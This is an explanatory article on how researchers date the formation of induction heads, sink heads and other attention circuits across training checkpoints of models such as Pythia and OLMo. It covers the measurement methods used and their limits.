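# When circuits other than induction heads form during language model training

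## Circuits, checkpoints and the induction head as reference case

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how the computations inside such a network produce its output. Most researchers in the field study finished models, but a smaller group studies checkpoints, the copies saved during training, to find out when particular components formed. The best-known component they study is the induction head, which lets a model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the same text. Much less is known about when other components form.

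### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with a set of attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP) block.

An attention head moves information between positions in the text. For each token, the head spreads a total weight of one over that token and the tokens before it, and "attends" to the tokens that get large weights. It then copies information from those tokens to the current position, in proportion to the weights. An MLP block handles each position separately. It expands the position's vector into a larger set of neurons, applies a simple nonlinear function to each, and compresses the result back to the original size. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez,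 Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a rough division of labour in which heads mostly route and combine information across positions, while MLP blocks often transform it and retrieve facts.

Neither kind of component replaces the vector it receives. Each adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream and treat it as the channel through which all layers communicate. Leaving aside a rescaling step, its value after layer $\ell$ is

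$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the token's starting vector and the two terms in the bracket are what the heads and the MLP block of layer $k$ add. After the last layer, the model converts the sum into one number for each token in its vocabulary, the logit, and the logits into probabilities.

Because each head adds its own term, a researcher can remove one term and see what the model loses, a test called ablation. In Pythia, a family of open models released for research on training (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), the smallest model has 48 heads to test (6 layers of 8) and the largest has 1,440 (36 layers of 40).

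Few behaviours come from a single head, so researchers speak of circuits. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) defines a circuit as the smallest set of components and connections that reproduces the model's behaviour on a task. One of the paper's tasks uses sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". In Pythia models, the circuit for this task includes heads that attend to the right name and copy it to the output, and other heads that lower the probability of the repeated name. Such circuits often contain less than 5% of a model's connections.

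### Checkpoints and three clocks

Pretraining is the long first stage of training. The model starts from random weights, and at each step the training program runs it on a batch of text, measures the loss, and adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one step, which researchers can load later and test as they would a finished model.

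A checkpoint's position in training can be given in steps, as a share of training completed, or in tokens seen, which is the amount of text the model has processed. Steps are comparable between runs only if the batches are the same size. The share completed depends on when the developers decided to stop, so the same number of tokens may be 1% of a short run and a much smaller share of a long one. Tokens seen is the best common measure, although it counts repeated text each time the model processes it. For example, the second version of Pythia was trained on text with near-duplicates removed, which left only 207 billion tokens, and its models go through that text about one and a half times.

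Each Pythia training step processes 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens. Step 1,000 falls at about 2.1 billion tokens, 0.7% of the 300-billion-token run.

| Pythia step | Tokens seen | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.1 billion | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 2.1 billion | 0.7% |
| 2,000 | 4.2 billion | 1.4% |
| 3,000 | 6.3 billion | 2.1% |
| 143,000 | 300 billion | 100% |

These rows are also neighbouring checkpoints, apart from the last. Biderman and colleagues saved the weights at initialisation, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps. That makes 154 checkpoints per model, against 30 for GPT-Neo and 8 for BLOOM, two earlier public families. The spacing is still coarse early in training. If one head forms at 2.5 billion tokens and another at 4 billion, both will first appear in Pythia's checkpoints at 4.2 billion.

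### How an induction head works

Elhage and colleagues discovered induction heads in toy transformers with two attention layers and no MLP blocks. Given the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", two heads in different layers together produce the obvious continuation, "sat".

1. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one just before it and copies information about that neighbour forward. The vector at "sat" now carries the information that "cat" came before.
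2. In the later layer, the induction head compares the current token, the second "cat", with this information at all earlier positions. It finds the match at "sat" and attends there.
3. The induction head copies "sat" to the current position and raises its logit.

The pair needs two layers because a head computes its attention weights only from the vectors at the two positions involved. The later head can find a match for "cat" at "sat" only if an earlier head has put "cat" into the vector there. Strictly speaking, the circuit is the pair, and "induction head" refers only to the later head.

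The pair implements a rule that does not depend on a stored table of which words tend to follow which, so it works on tokens that have never occurred together before. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) used this to recognise induction heads in larger models, where reading the mechanism off the weights is much harder. They fed the model a random sequence of tokens and then repeated it. A head counts as an induction head if it attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence (prefix matching) and its output raises that token's logit (copying). Heads vary continuously on both properties, with a clear group well above chance.

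### What Olsson and colleagues saw during training

Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic followed 34 transformers through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. At each checkpoint they gave every attention head a prefix-matching score. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training.

In-context learning, a model's ability to predict better as it gets more of the text to work with, improved in the same window. They measured it by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a passage than at the 50th. Before the window, the gap was under 0.15 nats (the unit of loss when one uses natural logarithms). Afterwards it was about 0.4 nats, which means the model gives the correct token about one and a half times the probability at position 500 that it gives at position 50. The gap stayed at that level for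 the rest of training and was much the same in small and large models.

The change was big enough to appear as a bump in the training loss, the only place where the curve did not flatten out steadily. The team looked at single tokens in the opening of a Harry Potter book and found what one would expect if the model had just acquired a copying rule. Prediction of the phrase "The Dursleys" improved sharply where it recurred, while prediction of "Mrs Potter" got worse, because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". Models with a single layer had no induction heads, no bump and little in-context learning.

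Olsson and colleagues called the event a phase change. They acknowledged that all of this evidence shows only that the heads and the improvement appeared at the same time, so some other change in that window could have caused both. No scheduled change in the learning rate or other settings occurred then, but nearly all the models had seen the same tokens in the same order, so the text itself might have determined the timing. That explanation is less likely because some small models that they trained on different data went through the same change, and because Tigges and colleagues, working outside Anthropic, later found that induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens in most Pythia models.

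To get beyond coincidence, the team altered the architecture so that induction heads would be easier to form. To decide where to attend, a head compares the current position with a vector for each position in the text, called its key. In the "smeared key" models, each head could mix the key at position $j$ with the key of the token before it:

$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

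Here $\alpha$ is a number that each head learns, and $\sigma$ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. The mixture replaces the previous-token head, so the whole circuit fits in one layer. One-layer models with smeared keys developed in-context learning, and in deeper models it appeared earlier than it did without smearing. This is good evidence that the circuit is the bottleneck, because the experiment changes when the circuit forms instead of only scoring finished checkpoints.

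The team also ran more than 50,000 ablations of single heads. In small models without MLP blocks, almost all in-context learning depended on the induction heads, from the start of the window to the end of training. For small models with MLP blocks, they considered the ablations only suggestive evidence on whether induction heads account for most in-context learning. They had no ablations for the full-size models, where a complete set takes a lot of compute. The claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models therefore rests mainly on correlation. It is also better supported for the time when the heads form than for the end of training, since the mechanism could change while the score stays flat. Later studies did find heads that change their role or are replaced by others.

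### Why this became the model case

It is unusually easy to determine when induction heads form during training. The prefix-matching score requires only random tokens and each head's attention pattern, so researchers can compute it for any checkpoint of any transformer. They still rely on it. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) tracks the average score of the top 2% of heads across checkpoints. The bump in the loss also showed researchers where in training to look. Induction heads drew interest because of their link to in-context learning, which lets a user give a model a new task in a prompt without retraining it.

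Almost no other circuit has all of these advantages. Olsson and colleagues point out that even learning arithmetic would make only a microscopic difference to the loss curve, which averages over many thousands of tokens. The circuit that picks "Mary" over "John" should be at least as hard to spot. Expectations about how circuits form were therefore shaped by a case that researchers could notice because it was large, which makes it a poor guide to smaller ones. There is already some evidence that circuits form in different ways. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) reports that, in models of about a billion parameters, induction heads and another common type of head formed at points 10 to 20 times apart in tokens seen, and that the induction heads were the ones that formed gradually.

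### Two meanings of "developmental interpretability"

One argument for studying training is that studying only the finished network can mislead researchers. Naomi Saphra, who specialises in language model training, gives an example in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*. In image classifiers, some neurons respond strongly to a single class, such as cats. These neurons look essential, but the network performs better if researchers keep them from developing during training, and Saphra compares them to vestigial organs.

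Work of this kind is often called developmental interpretability, a term with two meanings. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) applies it to any study of how mechanisms form, change and stabilise over training. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023) uses it in an older, narrower sense, for a research programme that uses tools from singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of statistical learning, and aims to understand a network one phase transition at a time. Barez and colleagues also use the narrower sense, and have a separate label, "Interpretability Across Time", for work that aims to forecast and steer what a model will learn. Most studies of when circuits form are developmental only in the broad sense. They apply methods built for finished models to one checkpoint after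 another.

The induction head was one of two main motivating examples for developmental interpretability. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* lists, among the ways the programme could fail, the possibility that induction heads form in a phase transition while almost everything else forms gradually, with no distinct marker. Settling this requires knowing when other circuits form. Which other circuits have researchers followed through pretraining, and what did they find? Why have so few been followed, when checkpoints have been public for years and Tigges and colleagues were already calling such work scarce in 2024? What is still unknown about the timing, including whether the order is fixed, what determines when each circuit forms, and how much the choice of measure affects whether a rise looks abrupt or gradual?

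## How a circuit is found and dated at a checkpoint

To date a circuit, a researcher runs the same test on a series of checkpoints and reports the first one that passes. The date depends on the test, the passing score, and how far apart the checkpoints are. Some tests measure only whether a single head attends in a particular way. In others, the researcher starts from a task, such as choosing "Mary" over "John", and searches the whole model for the components that perform it.

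### Pattern scores

The cheapest test is a pattern score, a number for how strongly a head attends in the way that defines its type. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, uses 2,000 test sequences of 256 tokens. In each, a random pair A B appears once among filler, and the sequence ends with a second A. For induction heads the target is B, and the score compares a head's attention to B from the second A with what B would get from a head that spread its attention evenly:

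$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{attention to the target positions}}{1/(T-k)}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens and $k$ is the number of target positions. A head that spreads its attention evenly scores about 1. Xu uses the same formula for other types of head by changing the target. The target is the preceding token for a previous-token head, an earlier copy of the current token for a duplicate-token head, and the first token of the text for a sink head, which attends there regardless of the text's content.

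Xu includes a head in the induction circuit once its score reaches 50, which is about a fifth of the head's attention. This conversion is approximate because the printed formula doesn't fit all the reported scores. It limits induction scores to 255, but Xu reports previous-token scores above a million. The baseline in the code is probably the attention the head gives to the other positions, which can be close to zero. A score of 50 would then be about a sixth of the head's attention, so the threshold would mean much the same, but differences between very high scores would mean little.

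The threshold of 50 comes from an experiment on Pythia 410M, where removing every head that scored at least 50 reduced the model's accuracy on the test sequences to zero. Xu then applied the threshold to larger models and checked it afterwards. In Pythia 1B, three heads score at least 50, and removing them has 94% of the full effect, but Xu considers the complete circuit to be six heads with scores of at least 30.

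When Xu scored the heads of Pythia 1B against randomly chosen wrong targets, 99% of the scores stayed below about 2 at all five checkpoints tested. A head can therefore be clearly above chance at 5 or 10, long before it reaches the threshold of 50, so a lower threshold would give an earlier date.

Some scores are computed from a head's weights instead of its attention. To score name-mover heads, which copy the right name to the output in the "John and Mary" task, Tigges and colleagues pass the vector for a name through the head's output weights and count how often that name is among the top five logits. For successor heads, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "3" into "4", they count how often the head raises the correct successor above every other candidate. These scores measure what a head would output if it attended to the right token, but not whether it does attend to that token.

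Tigges and colleagues get one curve per model by adding up the scores of all heads in the task's circuit at each checkpoint and rescaling the sum over training. The curve can therefore fall because heads lost the behaviour or because they dropped out of the circuit.

### Ablation and path patching

A pattern score shows what a head does but not whether the model depends on it, which ablation tests directly. The simplest version sets the head's output to zero, which is somewhat arbitrary because the later layers were trained with whatever the head normally adds. Mean ablation instead replaces the output with its average over many inputs.

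Removing any head does some damage, so as a control Xu also removes the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers and counts only the difference. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu's companion paper, gives an example from OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts model. Head 15 in layer 3 is a duplicate-token head whose induction score never exceeds 1. Removing it still lowers accuracy on the induction sequences by 3.2 percentage points, compared with about 0.5 for random heads in the same layer. The model got only about 5% of these sequences right with the head in place, so the drop is most of its accuracy. A researcher who relied on the induction score would have left this head out of the circuit.

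Patching replaces a component's activity with its activity on a second input, instead of removing it. The second input differs from the first in one detail that changes the right answer. In the "John and Mary" task, replacing "John gave a drink to" with "Mary gave a drink to" changes the answer from "Mary" to "John". The usual measure of the effect is the logit difference between the two names.

Path patching is a refinement that isolates the effect of one head (the sender) on particular later components (the receivers). Tigges and colleagues do it in three steps:

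1. They run the model on both sentences and save the activity of every head.
2. They run the original sentence again with all heads fixed at their saved values, except the sender, which gets its value from the altered sentence. They save what the receivers compute.
3. They run the original sentence once more, set the receivers to those values, and measure how far the logit difference moves.

Researchers average the result over many sentence pairs and work backwards from the output. First they find the heads that affect the logits directly, then the heads that affect those heads, and so on.

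### Searching for the smallest circuit

Patching needs a separate run of the model for every component or connection, which is too slow for a search through many checkpoints. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from gradients. For a component $c$ with activity $a_c$, the estimated effect of replacing its activity on the original input $x$ with its activity on the altered input $x'$ is

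$$\hat e_c = \big(a_c(x') - a_c(x)\big)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial a_c}$$

where $L$ measures performance on the task. The first factor is how much the component's activity changes, and the second is how sensitive the performance is to a small change in it. For a connection between two components, the method uses the gradient at the receiving end.

The estimate fails where the gradient is close to zero. Suppose that a later neuron is switched off on the original sentence. A small change in its input has no effect, although the full change to the altered sentence might switch it on. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, deal with this by averaging the gradient over several points between the two inputs. If $z$ and $z'$ are the token vectors of the original and altered sentences, the score becomes

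$$\hat e_c^{\,\mathrm{IG}} = \big(a_c(x') - a_c(x)\big)^{\top}\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\frac{\partial L\!\left(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\right)}{\partial a_c}$$

The recommended number of points for edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) is five ($m = 5$). The number of passes the method needs through the model does not grow with the number of components.

The scores only rank the connections, so the researcher still has to decide how many to keep. Tigges and colleagues take the connections with the highest absolute scores and look for the smallest circuit that keeps at least 80% of the whole model's performance when every connection outside it carries activity from the altered sentence. They use a binary search between one connection and 5% of all connections, trying a smaller circuit if one passes and a larger one if it fails. The circuit they find may not be the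 smallest that passes, because the search is only guaranteed to find that one if adding connections never lowers performance, and some heads make the right answer less likely. The circuit may also be incomplete, since Tigges and colleagues know of no definitive way to check that it contains everything relevant.

### Necessity and sufficiency

A circuit that reproduces the behaviour on its own might still be one the model could do without. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, therefore score a set of components for necessity and sufficiency separately. They study subject-verb agreement in Pythia models, with pairs such as "The key to the cabinet", which needs "is", and "The keys to the cabinet", which needs "are". Call the first sentence the base $b$ and the second the source $s$. The agreement gap is the model's average preference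 for the verb that fits the base:

$$G^{b} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(\text{is}\mid b)}{p(\text{are}\mid b)}\right], \qquad G^{s} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(\text{is}\mid s)}{p(\text{are}\mid s)}\right]$$

A model that has learned agreement has a positive $G^b$ and a negative $G^s$. For a set of components $C$,

$$\mathrm{Nec}(C) = \frac{G^{b} - G^{C\leftarrow \mathrm{avg}}}{G^{b}}, \qquad \mathrm{Suff}(C) = \frac{G^{b} - G^{C\leftarrow s}}{G^{b} - G^{s}}$$

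The arrows show whether Yao and colleagues replace the components' activity on the base sentence with its average over many sentences or with its value on the source sentence. Necessity is 1 if replacing the activity of $C$ with its average eliminates the preference. Sufficiency is 1 if swapping the activity of $C$ alone changes the verb as much as swapping the whole sentence.

To measure the size of a circuit, the researchers rank the neurons by a gradient score and take the smallest number $k$ for which the top $k$ neurons reach 50% on both measures. They test only values of $k$ that are powers of two and interpolate between them, so the sizes are estimates.

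The formulas also show why a circuit found before the model can do the task means little. If the model has no preference for the right verb, $G^b$ is close to zero, and necessity is one small random number divided by another. The 80% search has the same problem, because a circuit can easily reach 80% of a near-zero value by chance. Tigges and colleagues, who included early checkpoints in their search, consider the circuits from those checkpoints generally not meaningful.

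A circuit search only works once the model can perform the task, so it cannot reliably date a circuit any earlier than that. Even if half of the circuit's components were in place a billion tokens before the model could use them, the search would not reveal it. Pattern scores do not have this limit because they require only a definition of what the head should do.

### One head, two dates

The choice of test can greatly change the date assigned to a circuit. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* tracks head 4 of layer 4 in Pythia 1B, the model's strongest induction head at the end of training, by its induction score and by the diversity of its outputs. Xu calls the second measure the participation ratio, and it requires no assumption about what the head is for.

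To compute it, Xu records the head's output at the second A in each of the 2,000 test sequences. In Pythia 1B each output is a list of 256 numbers, so together they form a matrix with 2,000 rows and 256 columns. The singular values $\sigma_i$ of this matrix measure how strongly the outputs extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Xu turns their squares into shares and takes the exponential of the entropy:

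$$p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}, \qquad \text{diversity} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

If all outputs point in the same direction, one share is 1 and the diversity is 1. If they extend equally along ten directions, the diversity is 10. A head that adds much the same thing regardless of the text has a diversity near 1.

| Tokens seen (billions) | Output diversity | Induction score |
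|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.54 | 27.4 | 0.2 |
| 1.07 | 13.2 | 3.9 |
| 6.29 | 48.1 | 171.8 |
| 20.97 | 35.6 | 150.7 |
| 299.89 | 28.3 | 181.6 |

For the same head on the same test sequences, diversity jumps tenfold at 0.54 billion tokens, but the induction score doesn't pass 50 until 6.29 billion, about twelve times as many. At 0.54 billion tokens the head had begun to respond to the content of the text, but it gave B less attention than an even spread would have, so it was not yet doing induction.

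Xu found the same order, with diversity rising first, in all ten induction heads checked across three models. Rising diversity may therefore be an early sign that a head is specialising, but it does not show what the head is specialising in. In models of this size, the heads with the most diversity over training include general-purpose ones in the first two layers. High diversity also does not always reflect learning, since some first-layer heads in Pythia start at about 60 with random weights and then fall. The induction score is better for dating formation because it measures the behaviour that defines an induction head.

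### A date is an interval

The twelvefold gap is imprecise because the checkpoints are widely spaced. Xu's main set of checkpoints for Pythia 1B has none between 1.07 and 6.29 billion tokens, so the score could have passed 50 anywhere in that range. Diversity could have jumped anywhere between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens. The real gap could therefore be as small as twofold or as large as 47-fold.

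Another table in the same paper narrows the range, because Xu used different checkpoints for the comparison with random targets, including step 1,000, or 2.1 billion tokens. At that point one head in Pythia 1B already had an induction score of 125, which is above the threshold. The main results give 6.3 billion tokens for the first induction heads, three times as many. The table does not identify the head, but if it was head 4 of layer 4, the gap between the two first passing checkpoints shrinks from twelvefold to fourfold.

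A formation date is best read as an interval, from the last checkpoint that failed the test to the first that passed. Sometimes there is no failing checkpoint. OLMoE's first public checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens, already has its induction heads, so we can only say that they formed by then.

The same reading weakens Xu's headline comparison, in which induction heads form 10 to 20 times earlier than sink heads in the two OLMo-family models. Induction heads still form first, but the size of the gap is uncertain. In OLMo 1B, the third induction head met the criterion between 10 and 23 billion tokens, and sink heads became a majority between 117 and 264 billion, so the ratio is between about 5 and 26. In OLMoE, the ratio is at least 5 and has no upper limit.

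Wide spacing between checkpoints can also make gradual formation look abrupt. The induction score in the table above goes from 4 to 172 between neighbouring rows, but those rows are more than five billion tokens apart, so the rise could have been fairly gradual.

### Tracing backwards and searching afresh

A researcher can either identify the components in the final model and trace them back through earlier checkpoints, or search the whole model again at every checkpoint. Tracing back shows when the final components began doing their job, but it misses any others that did the job earlier and then stopped.

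Xu did both for induction heads. In Pythia 1B, two of the three final heads had passed the threshold by 6.3 billion tokens, which suggests that the circuit was mostly complete. The fresh search gives a different picture. Xu compares the heads that pass at that checkpoint, $A$, with the final ones, $B$, by their Jaccard overlap:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The result is 0.33. The figures are consistent if five heads passed at 6.3 billion tokens and only two of them were among the final three. In that case, a study that traced only the final heads would have missed the other three of those five.

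Tigges et al. and Yao et al. also search for the circuit again at each checkpoint. Some of the apparent change under this method is noise, because a head that scores close to the threshold of 50 will enter and leave the circuit without changing much. Xu therefore repeated the comparison with thresholds from 30 to 100. The overlap stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 in all three models, so noise near the threshold does not explain the turnover.

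Hanna and colleagues warn that overlap is no substitute for measuring faithfulness, meaning whether a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. Two circuits with few components in common may both reproduce that behaviour, so a low overlap between checkpoints shows that the list of components changed, but not that the model now solves the task differently.

### How much a circuit says about its task

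A high overlap may not mean much either. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested whether a circuit is consistent across examples of a task and specific to that task. The tests covered six tasks, including addition, the "John and Mary" task and multiple-choice science questions, and five models with up to 4 billion parameters. Li and Subramani ran every test with both EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP), which uses a modified gradient that treats the attention weights, among other things, as constants. The circuits consisted of either whole components (heads and MLP blocks) or single MLP neurons.

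For each of 1,000 examples $i$, Li and Subramani take the top-scoring units, usually the top 10%, as that example's circuit $C_i$. The task's circuit $S_P$ contains the units that appear in at least a share $P$ of these. Reuse is the average share of an example's circuit that the task's circuit covers:

$$\mathrm{Reuse}@P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S_P \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

Their necessity is not the same quantity as that of Yao and colleagues. It compares the damage from removing the circuit with the damage from removing a random set $R$ of the same size and the same mix of heads and MLP blocks:

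$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\mathrm{acc}(R\text{ removed}) - \mathrm{acc}(S_P\text{ removed})}{\mathrm{acc}(\text{intact model})}$$

Specificity is measured as the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is removed, minus the average accuracy it loses when the other five tasks' circuits are removed.

| At top 10% and $P$ = 50% | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
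|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Mean specificity gap (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Circuits made of whole components are consistent but hardly specific. With EAP-IG, removing the circuit for another task does almost as much damage as removing the task's own. Circuits made of neurons are much more specific but less consistent, because few of the same neurons recur from one example to the next. Mean ablation gave similar results to zero ablation, so the pattern does not depend on which of the two is used.

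A likely reason is that many components do general work that every task needs. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads, one of which was a sink head.

With EAP-IG, the component circuits of two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. The same overlap between an early and a late checkpoint is weak evidence that the model kept its method for a particular task, because it may only have kept components it uses across tasks. A fair comparison needs a baseline, such as the overlap with other tasks' circuits at the same checkpoint, and a single search method throughout. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, so changing the search method changed the circuit more than changing the task did.

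Tigges and colleagues used EAP-IG on whole components, so the warning applies to their overlap figures. It applies less to their head scores and path patching, which test what particular heads do.

Li and Subramani also examined ten checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, a model trained on about 4 trillion tokens. Eight come from the main stage of training and two from alternative versions of a final annealing phase, in which the developers lower the learning rate and train on about 51 billion tokens of selected text. Here a component had to appear in 95% of examples to count as reused, a stricter requirement than before. Reuse was highest in the first 32 billion tokens, at 44% to 67% depending on the task, and most of the decline came between 76 and 399 billion tokens.

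For most of the main stage, the model's accuracy was near chance on addition, the science questions and a multiple-choice task about the colours of objects, so there was little task-specific computation to find. The high early reuse therefore probably reflects components that affect any answer, and it isn't good evidence that circuits form early and then become less orderly. The clearest exception is the "John and Mary" task, where a larger circuit, made up of the top 30% of components, was necessary from 9 billion tokens to the end of the main stage.

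Accuracy then jumped during annealing, from 2% to 37% on addition, from 27% to 60% on the easier science questions, and from 38% to 98% on the colour task. Li and Subramani think this is probably because the selected text emphasises material similar to the tests. The phase adds only a little over 1% to the tokens seen, so the amount of text can hardly explain the jump. Dating any of these abilities by tokens seen would mostly show when the developers changed the training recipe. The necessity of the "John and Mary" circuit also fell during annealing, from 50–70% to 9–13%, so a study that stopped at the end of the main stage would have described a circuit that the finished model relies on much less.

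## Single attention heads followed through pretraining

Pattern scores take little enough compute that researchers can calculate them for every head at many checkpoints, so most published formation dates are for single heads of a known type. Three studies supply most of the dates for types other than induction heads. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* tracks previous-token, duplicate-token and sink heads. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) tracks function-vector heads, which carry a summary of the task in a prompt. *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) tracks retrieval heads, which fetch a particular fact from far back in a long text.

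### Previous-token and duplicate-token heads

Xu tracked Pythia 1B, which has 128 attention heads, and two models from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which have 256 each. OLMoE replaces each MLP block with 64 small "experts", only eight of which process any given token. Xu scored every head at eight to ten checkpoints per model and assigned it to the type on which it scored highest, if that score was above 30.

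An induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, so previous-token heads should form first or at the same time. Xu's dates cannot confirm this, because they mark the first checkpoint with at least 30 previous-token heads. Pythia had reached that number by 6.3 billion tokens, OLMoE by 20 billion (its first public checkpoint) and OLMo by 117 billion. OLMo already had three induction heads at 23 billion. Those induction heads may have relied on fewer than 30 previous-token heads, since a single good one may be enough. In three smaller models, Xu found exactly one head with an extreme previous-token score, in layer 3 of Pythia 160M, layer 5 of Pythia 410M and layer 6 of a 124-million-parameter model trained on web text.

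The strongest previous-token head is a better guide to when these heads first form than the thirtieth strongest. In all three of the larger models, it passed a threshold of 100 within about the first 2% of training, as the first induction heads did. The checkpoints are too far apart to show which came first. The diversity of the previous-token heads' outputs rose at the same checkpoint as their pattern score, whereas in induction heads the diversity rose first.

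Xu gives no formation date for duplicate-token heads, which attend to an earlier copy of the current token. The best-documented one is head 15 in layer 3 of OLMoE. Its duplicate-token score was 152 at 20 billion tokens and 181 at the end of training, so it formed before the first checkpoint AI2 released.

### What sink heads do

A head's attention weights always add up to one, so a head with nothing relevant to fetch still has to attend somewhere. In most models it attends to the first token, which is then called an attention sink. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports that in Llama 3 8B, the first token's value vector, which holds the content that a head copies, is much smaller than those of other tokens, so a head that attends there adds little to the residual stream. Gu, Pang and colleagues also trained models of up to a billion parameters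 with a form of attention whose weights need not add up to one, and no sinks appeared.

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that sinks also keep a model from mixing too much information between positions. Its experiments show that the sink forms at the first token whether or not training texts start with a special marker. If every training text starts with the marker, the model comes to rely on it, and removing it later greatly reduces performance.

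Gu and colleagues also measured when sinks form by training small models of about 60 million parameters (not counting the word embeddings) on text from the Pile, the collection used for Pythia. They counted a head as a sink if its average attention to the first token was above 0.3. Sinks emerged between steps 1,000 and 2,000, or about 1 to 2 billion tokens, and became more common as training went on. A lower learning rate delayed and weakened them. Stronger weight decay, a setting that pulls weights towards zero, raised the share of sink heads from 15% to 41%, but very strong weight decay eliminated them and damaged the model.

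### When sinks take over

Xu's three models are much larger, and sinks eventually make up most of their heads. The table gives the share of all heads that Xu classed as sinks. The 30% for Pythia at 21 billion tokens comes from adding up Xu's counts for each layer.

| Tokens seen (billions) | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | – | – |
| 6 | 11% | – | – |
| 20–23 | 30% | 0% | 3.5% |
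| 52 | – | 0% | – |
| 80 | 46% | – | – |
| 104–117 | – | 7% | 42% |
| 264 | – | 70% | – |
| 300 (Pythia), 419 (OLMoE) | 58% | – | 51% |
| 838 | – | – | 70% |
| 1,350–1,677 | – | 81% | 72% |
| 3,048–3,355 | – | 81% | 74% |
| 5,117 | – | – | 76% |

These shares depend on a lenient threshold. A score of 30 corresponds to only a little over a tenth of a head's attention, so some of these heads may attend mostly to other tokens.

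The first sinks in Pythia 1B appeared between 1 and 6 billion tokens, close to when they appeared in Gu and colleagues' small models. OLMo 1B still had none at 52 billion, and this delay remains unexplained. (Xu also mentions a sink in OLMo at 10 billion tokens, which conflicts with the counts.) AI2's *Model Card for OLMo 1B July 2024* (2024) lists the same peak learning rate and weight decay that Gu and colleagues used, so a lower learning rate doesn't explain the delay. Xu tested on random tokens and Gu and colleagues on ordinary text, but Pythia 1B showed sinks far earlier than OLMo on the same random-token test.

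Xu reports a 10- to 20-fold gap between induction heads and sinks in the two OLMo-family models, but besides relying on widely spaced checkpoints, this figure compares the date of the third induction head with that of the 128th sink. If both types are dated by their third head, OLMoE shows no measurable gap, because it already had its induction heads and nine sinks at its first checkpoint. In Pythia, both types passed three heads between 1 and 6 billion tokens. The first few sinks came clearly later only in OLMo, at 52 to 117 billion tokens against 10 to 23 billion for induction heads, a 2- to 12-fold gap. The data therefore support the narrower claim that sinks keep spreading long after the induction circuit has reached its final size.

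### Abrupt in one model, gradual in two?

Xu describes the jump from 7% to 70% in OLMo 1B as a sharp phase transition between adjacent published checkpoints, and the rise in the other two models as gradual. The two OLMo checkpoints are adjacent only among the ones Xu selected. They are 70,000 steps apart, and AI2 announced a checkpoint for every 1,000 steps, so there should be 69 more between them. Scoring a few of these would show whether the rise took 10 billion tokens or the whole 147 billion.

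The contrast is also weaker when measured per token. OLMo gained 63 percentage points over 147 billion tokens, an average of 0.43 points per billion. OLMoE gained 39 points between 20 and 104 billion tokens, an average of 0.46. OLMoE's early rise was therefore at least as steep, and it looks gentler mainly because Xu's checkpoints are spaced multiplicatively and happen to split the rise into smaller steps. The curves do differ later. OLMo had reached 70% by 264 billion tokens, while OLMoE slowed at around 50% and needed about 838 billion to reach 70%.

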